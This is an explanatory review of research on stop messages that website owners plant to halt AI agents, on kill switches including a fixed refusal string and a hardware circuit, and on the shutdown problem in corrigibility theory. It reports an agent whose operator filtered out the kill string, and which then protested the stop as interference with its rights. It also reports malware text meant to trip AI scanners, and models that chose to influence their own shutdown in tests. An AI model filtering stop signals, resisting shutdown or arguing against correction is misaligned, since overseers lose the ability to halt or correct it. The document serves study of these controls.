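The plain command is a forged system message that imitates the format of a developer's instructions to the model and orders it to stop. The legal warning is a notice in ordinary prose that forbids automated access, cites American, British and European law on computer misuse, and tells any AI reading it to leave. The optimised string is gibberish that an algorithm assembled, token by token, to make a small Llama model refuse.

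The fourth message, which Lee and colleagues call AutoGuard, is the product of a search. One language model wrote candidate messages and revised those that failed, until 100 of them had each stopped an agent at least once. A bandit algorithm then chose among the 100. The name comes from slot machines, since the algorithm resembles a gambler who tries every machine but spends more turns on those that have paid out. It ran for 500 rounds, an average of five per candidate. In each round it tested one candidate on ten harmful tasks, using five models that do not appear in the final benchmark. A success earned

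reward = 1 + 0.1 × *D*ₘ + 0.1 × *D*ₚ,

where *D*ₘ is the share of earlier attempts that had failed against that model and *D*ₚ the share that had failed against that jailbreak pattern. Stopping a model that had resisted 80 per cent of attempts, under a pattern that had resisted half, earned 1.13 instead of 1. The bonus steers the search towards messages that also work in the hard cases.

Lee and colleagues wanted a message that would lead the model to conclude that its task was illegitimate, rather than one it would simply obey. The winning text only partly does this. It is written as a policy under which nobody has authorised the model to do anything with the page, which gives the model some reason to stop. But it also tells the model to refuse whatever the task is, so little in it would allow a legitimate agent to continue.

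### How often the agents stopped

| Agent | Learned message | Plain command | Legal warning | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 57% | 63% | 30% | 5% |
| Multimodal | 70% | 71% | 37% | 4% |
| Told to ignore stop messages | 16% | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Uncensored | 39% | 36% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Mean of the 13 combinations | 47.1% | 46.3% | 22.6% | 3.7% |

The best single result was 98.11 per cent, for the learned message against the multimodal agent on Grok-4.3. The learned message was the best found in a 500-round search, but its overall mean was only negligibly higher than that of the plain command, a forged order that anybody could write in ten minutes. The command did better in 5 of the 13 combinations.

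The choice of model made more difference than the choice between those two messages. GPT-5.2 had a halt rate of 46.2 per cent and Gemma 4 had one of 8.9 per cent, averaged over all four messages and three agents. A website owner usually can't tell which model a visiting agent uses, and so can't predict whether the message will work.

The learned message and the command had similar averages, but the search for the learned message used only the three kinds of task that Lee and colleagues had added. On the uncensored agent, the learned message did far better on those three than on the five kinds not used in the search.

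| Uncensored agent | Three kinds of task used in the search | Five other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned message | 67.7% | 5.6% |
| Plain command | 45.3% | 25.6% |

Gemma 4 shows the same pattern. As a default agent it halted in 83 of the 100 data-collection tasks but in no more than 18 per cent of any of the five inherited kinds. The learned message carried over to the inherited tasks much better on stronger models, with halt rates between 83 and 100 per cent for the multimodal agents running Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2. The message halted between 83 and 99 per cent of default agents copying a staff list, depending on the model. That is encouraging for the university, but the search for the message had used tasks of exactly this sort.

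Some of these agents might have stopped anyway. With no message on the page, GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8 per cent of the harmful tasks and Qwen3.6 only 60.5 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower rates of early refusal in the runs with messages. Lee and colleagues partly checked this by recording how often the agent's written reasoning cited the message as the reason for halting. Default agents shown the learned message cited it in 88 to 93 per cent of halts, so the message appears to have caused most of them. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore such messages, the share was 20 per cent, so the model's own refusals probably account for much of its 18.5 per cent halt rate.

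The optimised string was at a disadvantage in the benchmark, which tested it on models other than the one it was tuned to. Lee and colleagues therefore ran it on the original Llama model, in the plain text setting used for tuning. It halted 14.0 per cent of tasks of the kinds used in tuning and 2.4 per cent of other tasks. On Qwen3.6 in the same setting, it halted 3.0 per cent. Tuning such a string to work even moderately well requires a copy of the target model and a fixed context, and a website owner has neither. A string tuned on real web pages and several models at once might do better.

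### Agents that have been told to carry on

A few paragraphs of standing instructions cut the command's mean halt rate from 63 to 8 per cent and the learned message's from 57 to 16 per cent. With those instructions in place, the learned message's halt rate was highest on Grok-4.3, at 32 per cent, and only 1 per cent on Gemma 4. Criminals who set up agents can write instructions like these and are the people most likely to do so, which makes the stop messages weakest against them.

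Developers' defences against prompt injection also make ordinary agents more likely to ignore stop messages. A future agent could behave perfectly well towards its own developer and still ignore every such message.

For that reason the halt rate is an odd measure of corrigibility, although Lee and colleagues present it as one. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for the system, and the owner of a website the agent visits isn't one of them. An agent that stops for any forged notice may just be gullible. The tests are also less demanding than experiments in which people tell the model that they will shut it down, since the model only has to give up a task.

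### Why the legal warning depends on the model's training

The legal warning stopped 73 per cent of default agents running GPT-5.2, 3 per cent of those running Gemma 4 and 0.16 per cent of uncensored agents. Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to what each model learned in safety training. The warning says that continuing would break the law, which can stop a model only if training has disposed it to avoid unlawful acts. People who make uncensored models try to remove such dispositions.

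The plain command doesn't need them. It works by looking like an instruction from the developer, and even an uncensored model has to follow instructions to be useful as an agent. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing safety training changes how a model responds to harmful requests from its user, but mostly doesn't change how it responds to text found on a page. That would explain why the command still halted 36 per cent of uncensored agents.

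The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The uncensored agent runs on Qwen3.5, and the benchmark has no results for the same model with its safety training intact. The nearest comparison is Qwen3.6, whose default agents heeded the warning only 14 per cent of the time. Training also can't explain all the variation, because GPT-5.2's rate fell from 73 to 37 per cent in the multimodal agent, while Grok-4.3's rose from 28 to 64. Respect for the law is probably necessary for the warning to work, but how the agent processes the page also matters.

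### What the messages do to legitimate agents

Lee and colleagues also put each message in the path of agents doing the 250 legitimate tasks, using GPT-5.2. With no message, the agents completed 78.66 per cent of them. To compare the damage with the benefit, the benchmark uses a ratio called cost per kill:

cost per kill = (legitimate tasks completed without the message − legitimate tasks completed with it) / harmful tasks halted.

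For the learned message, this is (78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 = 1.13. For the command, it is (78.66 − 0.80) / 52.90 = 1.47.

| Message | Legitimate tasks completed | Harmful tasks halted | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.66% | – | – |
| Learned message | 22.00% | 49.96% | 1.13 |
| Plain command | 0.80% | 52.90% | 1.47 |
| Legal warning | 1.60% | 31.88% | 2.42 |
| Optimised string | 48.39% | 6.12% | 4.95 |

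The third column shows the share of all harmful tasks, including those GPT-5.2 had already refused, averaged over its default, multimodal and pre-instructed agents. It is therefore lower than the halt rates for the default agent alone.

The command and the warning block almost every agent, harmful or not. The learned message is the most selective of the three that work, but it still prevents nearly three-quarters of legitimate agents' successes. The optimised string prevents fewer only because it has so little effect overall. Even so, it cuts legitimate agents' success rate by 30 percentage points, which suggests that meaningless clutter on a page can confuse an agent without halting it.

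Cost per kill compares two percentages, so it weights harmful and legitimate tasks as if they were equally common, which they aren't on most websites. If agents bring 1,000 tasks to a site and 10 are harmful, the learned message would halt about 5 of the harmful tasks and spoil about 561 legitimate ones that would otherwise have succeeded, or 112 for each harmful task halted.

Lee and colleagues suggest putting the message only on pages where harm concentrates, such as bulk exports, payments and account settings. If all 10 harmful tasks in the example pass through the export page but only 50 of the legitimate ones do, the message spoils about 28 legitimate tasks, or fewer than 6 for each harmful one it halts. This is a large improvement and doesn't require a better message, but the approach works only if harmful agents use the export page instead of collecting the same names from 200 separate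 profiles.

The other suggestion is to make the message conditional, so that it stops only agents doing a forbidden task, or to penalise damage to legitimate agents during the search. Either would be worth trying, but a conditional message would work only if the model recognised its own task as forbidden, and the jailbreak wording is meant to prevent that recognition.

### How much weight the results can bear

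Lee and colleagues ran each combination once because of the cost. With 550 tasks, chance could move a rate near 50 per cent by about 4 points either way, and by more here because the tasks are variations on 55 requests. Only the small differences in the tables could therefore be due to chance.

The benchmark also covers only agents that browse the web, not those that write and run code, control a whole computer or operate a robot, and its legitimate tasks ran on a single model. It doesn't measure harm either, since an agent that never halts may still fail at its task, and one that halts late may already have posted the divisive comment. The uncensored agent stopped partway through 19 per cent of tasks with the command and 14 per cent with the learned message, and the headline rates exclude these late halts.

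The benchmark guarantees that the agent receives the stop message. On an ordinary website, the message may not reach the agents that visit, and people who have tried stop messages on their own sites have run into this problem. Nobody has published comparable rates for how often such messages get through.

### Fixed strings

A developer can remove most of the uncertainty about whether a model will obey a stop message by having software outside the model look for an exact string and cut the model off when it appears. In September 2025, Anthropic's developer guide to streaming refusals gave programmers such a string, which they could send to Claude to test whether their software handled a refusal correctly. The string was a descriptive label followed by a code of 64 hexadecimal digits. There are about 10⁷⁷ such codes, so nobody would produce this one by accident.

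People soon used the string as a kill switch. Aphyr's *Blocking Claude* describes adding it to every page of a blog to discourage AI-generated spam. Two problems could keep the string from reaching Claude. Claude often used a stored copy of a page when it appeared to be downloading the page, so it missed a newly added string. The string also worked only inside one kind of page markup.

Wikipedia editors tried the string on a working agent in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how an agent built on Claude had been writing encyclopedia articles, against the site's rules. An editor posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding. Less than a week later, another editor asked the blocked account a question, and the agent resumed and answered. Someone posted the string again, with no effect. The agent then drafted a complaint about the editors,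 calling the string interference with its right to take part in the discussion. An editor who searched the public record of the agent's code found that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

The agent gives its version on its own blog, in *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026). The editor had announced that it was "time to test the claude killswitch". Sessions then ended without an error message, and the records showed only usage policy violations, which misdirected the search for the cause. Finding the string took twelve hours, after which the operator's software removed it from incoming text. An AI agent's blog is poor evidence of what happened inside its software, but this account agrees with the editor's findings on the main point.

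The string worked perfectly until the operator knew about it. In KILLBENCH's terms, compliance was close to certain, but delivery fell sharply once the operator knew. A fixed string is easy to detect and to filter because it never varies, whereas the learned message and the command can be reworded.

By May 2026, the version of Anthropic's guide titled *Streaming refusals* no longer contained the string. The string also no longer stops Claude, according to the security write-up Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

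### Who can plant a message

Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can use a stop message, including people with no right to stop it. For example, a competitor could stop a shop's customer-service agent with one comment. Frichette lists support tickets, shared documents, program logs and group chats among the places where an outsider could have planted Anthropic's string. If the software around the model stored and replayed the conversation, a single planted string would have blocked every later request until somebody removed it.

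Agents that look for wrongdoing are among those people most want to keep running. The security researcher Olejnik points out that a reserved string hidden in a document could end an automated assessment before any of its checks had run. Malware writers have tried something similar without a reserved string. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes malicious software packaged with text meant to set off an AI scanner's safety filter, so that the scanner stops reading before it reaches the harmful part, even though the model may be capable of recognising it. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, covers a similar case and notes that conventional detection methods still work on such files.

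False stops can also be accidental, because any page that prints a stop message to explain it can trigger a stop. Lee and colleagues reproduce their four messages in an appendix, where they ask any AI tool reviewing the paper to treat the messages as inert text.

People can't filter or misuse a stop message they have never seen, but the message is hard to keep secret once it has been used. It has to appear in text that the agent reads, and whoever runs the agent can usually read that text too, so an operator who investigates can find it. A reader of Aphyr's blog complained that publishing the trick would lead someone to write a filter for it. Aphyr answered that the string was in Anthropic's own documentation, and that anyone who wanted it kept quiet should take the matter up with Anthropic.

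### A coded signal to a circuit in the chip

Cryptography can solve this problem because it lets everyone know how a signal works while only the holder of a key can send one. Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), applies it to a stop circuit built into a graphics processor. A trusted monitor outside the AI system decides when to stop it and sends a 64-byte message, which the circuit checks against a secret key stored on the chip. If the message is genuine, the circuit slows or disables the processor's computation.

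The check also uses a counter, which lets the circuit reject any message it has already accepted. Someone who recorded a genuine stop signal therefore can't reuse it. Anthropic's string lacked this protection, so it worked for anyone who copied it from a web page.

The circuit watches data on its way to the processor's memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. The design is partly a conceptual switch because the signal can travel in ordinary sentences. A language model turns any sentence into a long list of numbers that reflect its meaning, and Forzani chooses sentences whose numbers encode the 64-byte message. Recovering the message takes a full run of a language model, so a simple search for a known string would find nothing. The model doesn't have to understand the sentences as an order or agree to anything, because the circuit does the stopping.

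The disguise is the weakest part. Forzani found that a statistical test can pick out the sentences by measuring how improbable each one is according to a language model. The program that decodes them also produces processor activity that differs from normal use. An operator who spotted either sign could try to keep the sentences from reaching the chip. If that worked, the signal would not be delivered, as happened with the string on Wikipedia.

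The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area. It checks a signal in about 1,376 clock cycles, a little over a microsecond on a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second. Forzani implemented it in hardware description code for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepts genuine signals and rejects repeated ones. That is far from a test on a manufactured chip running a large model, and the design doesn't cover processors already in use.

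Requiring a key also excludes most of the people for whom stop messages seemed promising. Hugging Face, for example, would not have held the key to the chips running the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. Lee and colleagues would like to replace stop messages with a shared protocol, in which a website states its limits through an authenticated channel in a form that agents must honour. This would let a site's owner stop an agent without giving the same power to everyone who can post a comment there. But developers would have to build their agents to respect the channel, and the operator of a harvesting agent could choose software that doesn't.

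## Designing an agent that lets itself be stopped

An agent's operator can filter out a stop message or block a coded signal, and a capable agent could do the same by itself. Some researchers therefore try to design agents that have no reason to interfere with a stop. They work on the agent's preferences, by which they mostly mean patterns of choice. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it reliably picks the first when it could have either. In this sense a chess program prefers winning to losing, whether or not it wants anything.

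### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and three colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) how to build an agent that accepts correction. Thorstad restates their criteria in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under these criteria, the agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and remain correctable as it changes.

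Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces this to three requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A program that does nothing meets the first two, so the difficulty is meeting all three. Thornley includes the third because developers may decide to build unsafe agents if the only safe ones they can build are useless.

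The problem doesn't arise for every system. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, almost certainly has no information about its off-switch and no way to affect it, so its preferences make no difference to whether it shuts down. An agent with access to its own servers, or to the people who run them, may be able to prevent a shutdown.

### Why many goals favour staying on

Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds more generally that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals. An agent could therefore resist shutdown without valuing its own existence.

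Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument mathematically in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it with a small environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left or right, or shut down. It can make further moves from either room, but none after shutting down. Suppose an agent could remain in any of ten states, including shutdown, and each state has a randomly assigned value. A patient agent heads for the most valuable state, so it chooses shutdown in about one case in ten.

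Training may leave much of an agent's goal undetermined, even though developers don't assign goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that has learned to score well in training and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down. For any set of learned values that makes shutdown the best choice there, another set can be made by swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. Both sets fit the training equally well, because neither state appeared in it. Under the new set, the agent can collect shutdown's old value repeatedly by staying on, whereas shutting down yields a value only once, so a patient enough agent will stay on. If there are many such states, most of the sets of values that fit the training favour staying on.

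### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. For example, the agent might value staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 |
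| Try to prevent the pressing | 10% | 9.4 |
| Try to cause the pressing | 90% | 4.6 |

The agent tries to prevent the pressing. If it valued shutdown more than staying on, it would try to cause it. The theorem doesn't need these numbers, only six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
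- Shifting probability between outcomes it values equally makes no difference to it.
- If it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result. The second theorem shows why such agents are rare. It assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that an agent with no preference between two options values them equally and would prefer either one if it were slightly improved. Thornley imagines an agent that can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life before shutdown, and that always prefers more facts in a life of given length. If it values 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one equally, it must prefer 4 in the short life to 2 in the long one. Each short life can therefore be equal in value to at most one long life, so at most 6 of the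 36 possible pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason to shorten or lengthen its life.

The third theorem shows that more patient agents would give up more now to interfere with the shutdown button. Interfering takes time and computing power that the agent could otherwise use for its task. But if the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Developers could make agents less patient by rewarding early results more highly, but this would also make them less useful for work that takes time.

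A developer might train the agent not to interfere with the button, which would violate the third condition in the list. Thornley worries that the agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that training covered, when there are many others, including persuading people not to press the button. He also worries that it may learn an aversion that holds in training but fails when an unusually valuable opportunity comes up. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to rule out either problem. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution. He finds no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly keep it safe to shut down.

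### Compensation for shutting down

The oldest design compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Soares and colleagues examined it in their 2015 paper. In the example above, staying on is worth 10 and shutting down 4, so the designer adds 6 whenever someone presses the button. All three options are then worth 10, and the agent has no reason to favour any of them. This breaks Thornley's first condition, because the amount added depends on what else the agent could have had.

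A small error in the reward for shutdown would change the agent's behavior. With a reward of 5.9 it would resist shutdown, and with 6.1 it would seek it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls striking this balance nearly impossible. Even when the balance is right, the agent has no reason to maintain or repair the shutdown button.

The timing of the compensating reward matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a simple version in which the compensation equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the point where someone may press the button. Suppose one route to a goal passes the button and yields a reward of 8, while a detour around it yields 10. At the button, the agent would receive 8 whether or not someone presses it, so it would be indifferent, but it takes the detour and never gets there. Setting the compensation to what the agent would have received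 by avoiding shutdown, 10 in this case, removes the reason for the detour.

An indifferent agent may also build or start other agents that have no shutdown button. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, notes that Soares and colleagues proved that their own designs did not rule this out and considered the problem wide open. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore count a system as shut down only when any agents under it have also shut down. They also require the system to keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown when that would be beneficial.

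Two later designs try to avoid the balancing. *Absolutist AI* would let the agent prefer that nobody press the button, but give it strict duties to allow the press and to comply with it. The agent would have a motive to look for loopholes, so the designer would have to specify the duties precisely and train them in reliably. Thornley's worries about aversions therefore apply here too.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) changes the training instead. The agent learns to plan as if it could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, so it gains nothing by preventing requests. It also learns to accept a request once someone makes it. Hudson presents the method as applicable to any goal and extends it to cover new agents that the first one creates. However, an agent that plans this way has little reason to prepare for a real shutdown, for example by leaving a half-finished job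 in a safe state.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid a place where people keep interrupting it, because it gets less reward there. According to Perez's summary of *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, the agent may even learn to disable the red button used to interrupt it.

Their solution depends on how the agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the value of each action from the reward it brings and from what can follow. Two standard methods treat the second part differently:

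Q-learning: value = reward now + value of the best next action

SARSA: value = reward now + value of the next action actually taken.

Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors, worth 6, or fetch boxes from outside, worth 10. Half the time it tries to go outside, someone stops it at the door and it earns nothing. SARSA includes these interruptions in its estimate and values the trip at 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses only the value of the best next action, which is to carry on, so it values the trip at 10 and the robot keeps going outside. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, and that SARSA can be modified so that it doesn't either.

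This is one of the few designs that researchers have tested in experiments, but it only addresses what the robot learns from interruptions after which it goes back to work. An agent that already has a model of the world, including its off-switch, could work out that it would lose 10 by being shut down, even if no one had ever interrupted it.

### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their off-switch game, the agent tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the agent off. If the person knows better, the agent can learn from their decision.

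Suppose the agent estimates that an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. A judge who errs 20 per cent of the time blocks one in five good actions and allows one in five bad ones.

| The agent's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 8 |
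| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 7 |

The agent defers to the perfect judge and bypasses the fallible one. If *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* the judge's error rate, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The agent therefore defers only if

*e* < 1 − *p*,

that is, only if the judge errs less often than the agent would by acting at once. Here the limit is 10 per cent. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of itself would accept no more than 1 per cent, so it becomes harder to stop as it grows more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

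The agent has more reason to defer to a person when the possible harm is larger. If the bad outcome is worth −50 instead of −10, acting at once has an expected value of 4, and deferring to the same fallible judge has an expected value of 6.2. The agent therefore defers, because avoiding most of the bad actions outweighs losing some of the good ones.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the agent might not defer, because it may not value learning what the person prefers or may not be certain to learn the person's actual preferences. Carey raises the possibility that the designer has made a mistake in the agent's model of what people value. If that model leaves out the bad outcome, the agent has *p* = 1 and gains nothing by deferring to anyone.

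Hudson objects that the result holds only for an agent that is already trying to achieve what a person wants, and that nobody has a reliable way to build one. An agent with some other goal would treat the person's decision as an obstacle.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon extend the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Their agent receives a shutdown instruction and information about the person's preferences. They require the person's preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent. According to Perez, they also conclude that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than any reward from the task. The agent in the example would then never bypass a fallible judge to gain one extra point. But any nonzero chance of an infinite penalty also outweighs every task, so the agent might neglect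 its work to remove even a tiny chance of disobeying.

### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Pamela Robinson designed a shutdown-seeking AI, which works for people in return for being shut down. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had suggested a similar arrangement in 2016. This kind of agent easily meets Thornley's first requirement but breaks the second, because it has a strong incentive to get the button pressed.

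In his forum post *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley explains that an agent that wants to be shut down could easily get people to press the button by behaving in ways they dislike. By his third theorem, a patient agent would also divert effort from its task to causing its own shutdown. The people in charge must make shutdown hard enough for the agent to bring about that it does its work first, but making it too hard would weaken the switch.

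*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which an agent does not resist shutdown as long as it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down. Such a delay may make a kill switch ineffective.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

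Thornley's own design drops the assumption that preferences are complete. His forum post contrasts two kinds of indecision. Someone offered two envelopes with three dollars in each will take whichever gets an extra dollar, but someone undecided between careers as an accountant and as a clown may stay undecided when the accountant's salary goes up slightly. Thornley calls the second kind a preferential gap.

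The design gives the agent no preference between lives of different lengths, where a life is everything the agent does until shutdown. The fact-finder still prefers 5 facts to 4 when both lives are short or both are long, which makes it useful. But it has no preference within any of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life, however many facts either contains. When an agent like this can choose the length of its life, it chooses at random and then does its best in the time it has.

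This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. Outside simple test environments, hardly any action determines exactly when shutdown happens; it only changes the probabilities. Thornley argues that in those cases the agent will also satisfy a condition called neutrality, which means it won't accept a worse result at every possible length of time before shutdown just to make some lengths more likely.

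For example, an agent writing a legal brief might face a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a brief that scores 3 out of 10, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, which would leave a brief that scores 9. The agent could spend time making the late shutdown more likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 65%, score 3 | 35%, score 9 | 5.1 |
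| Influence the shutdown | 25%, score 1 | 75%, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score would influence the shutdown, but a neutral agent would not, because doing so lowers its score whether the shutdown comes early or late.

The protection therefore depends on interference leaving the agent worse off in some way. Thornley says that people can ensure it always does, if only slightly. Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent does when influencing shutdown has no downside, and it permits interference that improves the result for at least one possible shutdown time without worsening it for any other.

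### Training for neutrality

To train this behaviour, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, pay an agent less each time it chooses a length it has already chosen. The agent goes through a series of rounds that look identical to it. In round *i* its reward is

*λ*^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (score / best possible score for the chosen length),

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long life in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth, a perfect score in another long life earns 0.9², or 0.81. A perfect score in a short life earns 0.9⁻², or 1.23. An agent that can't tell which lengths it chose earlier can't simply alternate, so its best policy is to choose at random.

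After a first test on very simple agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried the method on neural networks in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins of different values. One square holds a button that delays shutdown. Two measures matter. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

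which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share it collects of the coins available in a life of the length it chose. The scores below are for maps the agents had not seen in training, using two standard learning methods, PPO and A2C.

| Learning method and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
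| PPO, equal-length reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, equal-length reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time and the other about 21 per cent. The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorising the training maps, because the ordinary agents did better on those maps.

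They also fine-tuned four language models on written choices between shutdown times. On October 7, 2026, they replaced the original results, which partly reflected the order of the answer options. The corrected *Towards shutdownable agents* uses test questions like the one about the legal brief. The table shows how often the models chose to influence the shutdown. In the last two columns, doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

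| Model | Ordinary training | Equal-length training | Small gain: ordinary | Small gain: equal-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, although the models were trained only on choices without probabilities. It doesn't seem to have just made their answers more random, because they still chose sensibly when influencing the shutdown was plainly good or plainly bad for the score. But on the main test all four still chose to influence the shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more, whereas a fully neutral model would never do so. The questions were also hypothetical. Other experiments have tested whether models interfere with a real shutdown procedure.

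Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to be reliably neutral may be as hard as training it to share human aims, which would make neutrality a poor safeguard if training it to share those aims fails. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train, because how long an agent runs is easy to observe and therefore easy to reward accurately. The design also doesn't by itself stop an agent from creating other agents that lack neutrality. In a discussion under the paper, defenders of the design reply that an exact copy would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide what it was doing if the only purpose of hiding was to avoid shutdown.

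### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad doubts that these theorems support the larger fears people attach to them. He asks only whether it is hard to design a competent agent that would stop on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that agents may resist shutdown in other situations. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do great damage arguably ought to encourage its own shutdown.

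Thorstad's main argument is that Thornley's agent considers the button before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it once told to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. It also means that tampering with the button would defy the people who made the request, so an agent with some regard for what people want will no longer be indifferent to tampering.

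The off-switch example shows how much the evidence can do. Before the request, the agent gives the action a 10 per cent chance of being bad. The judge who errs 20 per cent of the time tells it to stop, which happens in 80 per cent of bad cases and 20 per cent of good ones. The chance that the action is bad rises to

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31 per cent.

If the harm is −10, continuing is still worth +3.8, so the agent ignores the request. If the harm is −50, continuing is worth −8.5, so it stops. Continuing and stopping are equally good when the harm is −22.5. A request from a fallible person can therefore fail to prevent a modest harm but still prevent a catastrophe, which is the case that concerns Thorstad. All this assumes that the harm counts in the agent's own goal. An agent that values only the number of facts it finds would treat the request mostly as a sign that someone is about to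 press the button.

Thorstad makes a related point about instrumental convergence. An agent may have many goals, and staying on can help with one while hindering others, such as respect for human wishes. A catastrophe would also set back most goals. To conclude that agents will still resist shutdown, one has to say what their goals are and how much each one matters to them.

Thorstad objects more specifically to Krakovna and Kramar's argument, which treats every set of values that fits the training as equally likely. He argues that someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake is still more likely to walk away than to steal it, because people generalise from what they know about theft. Modern AI systems generalise too, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings will probably honour many in unfamiliar ones. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar don't claim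 that their setting is common or that it involves catastrophe.

Finally, Thorstad argues that the equal-length design gives up too much performance. In his gridworld, a life lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent can collect one coin in the short life and two in the long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long life offers 100 coins instead, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because that measure compares it only with other lives of the same length. Thorstad likens this to refusing to pay tax because you will be richer for not paying whether or not you go to jail, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

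### Answers open to defenders

Several answers were in print before Thorstad's paper or appear in work he discusses. The others are arguments that defenders could make.

| Thorstad's objection | Possible answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A request is evidence of danger | It moves only an agent that already aims at what people want | Published: Hudson makes this point about the off-switch game |
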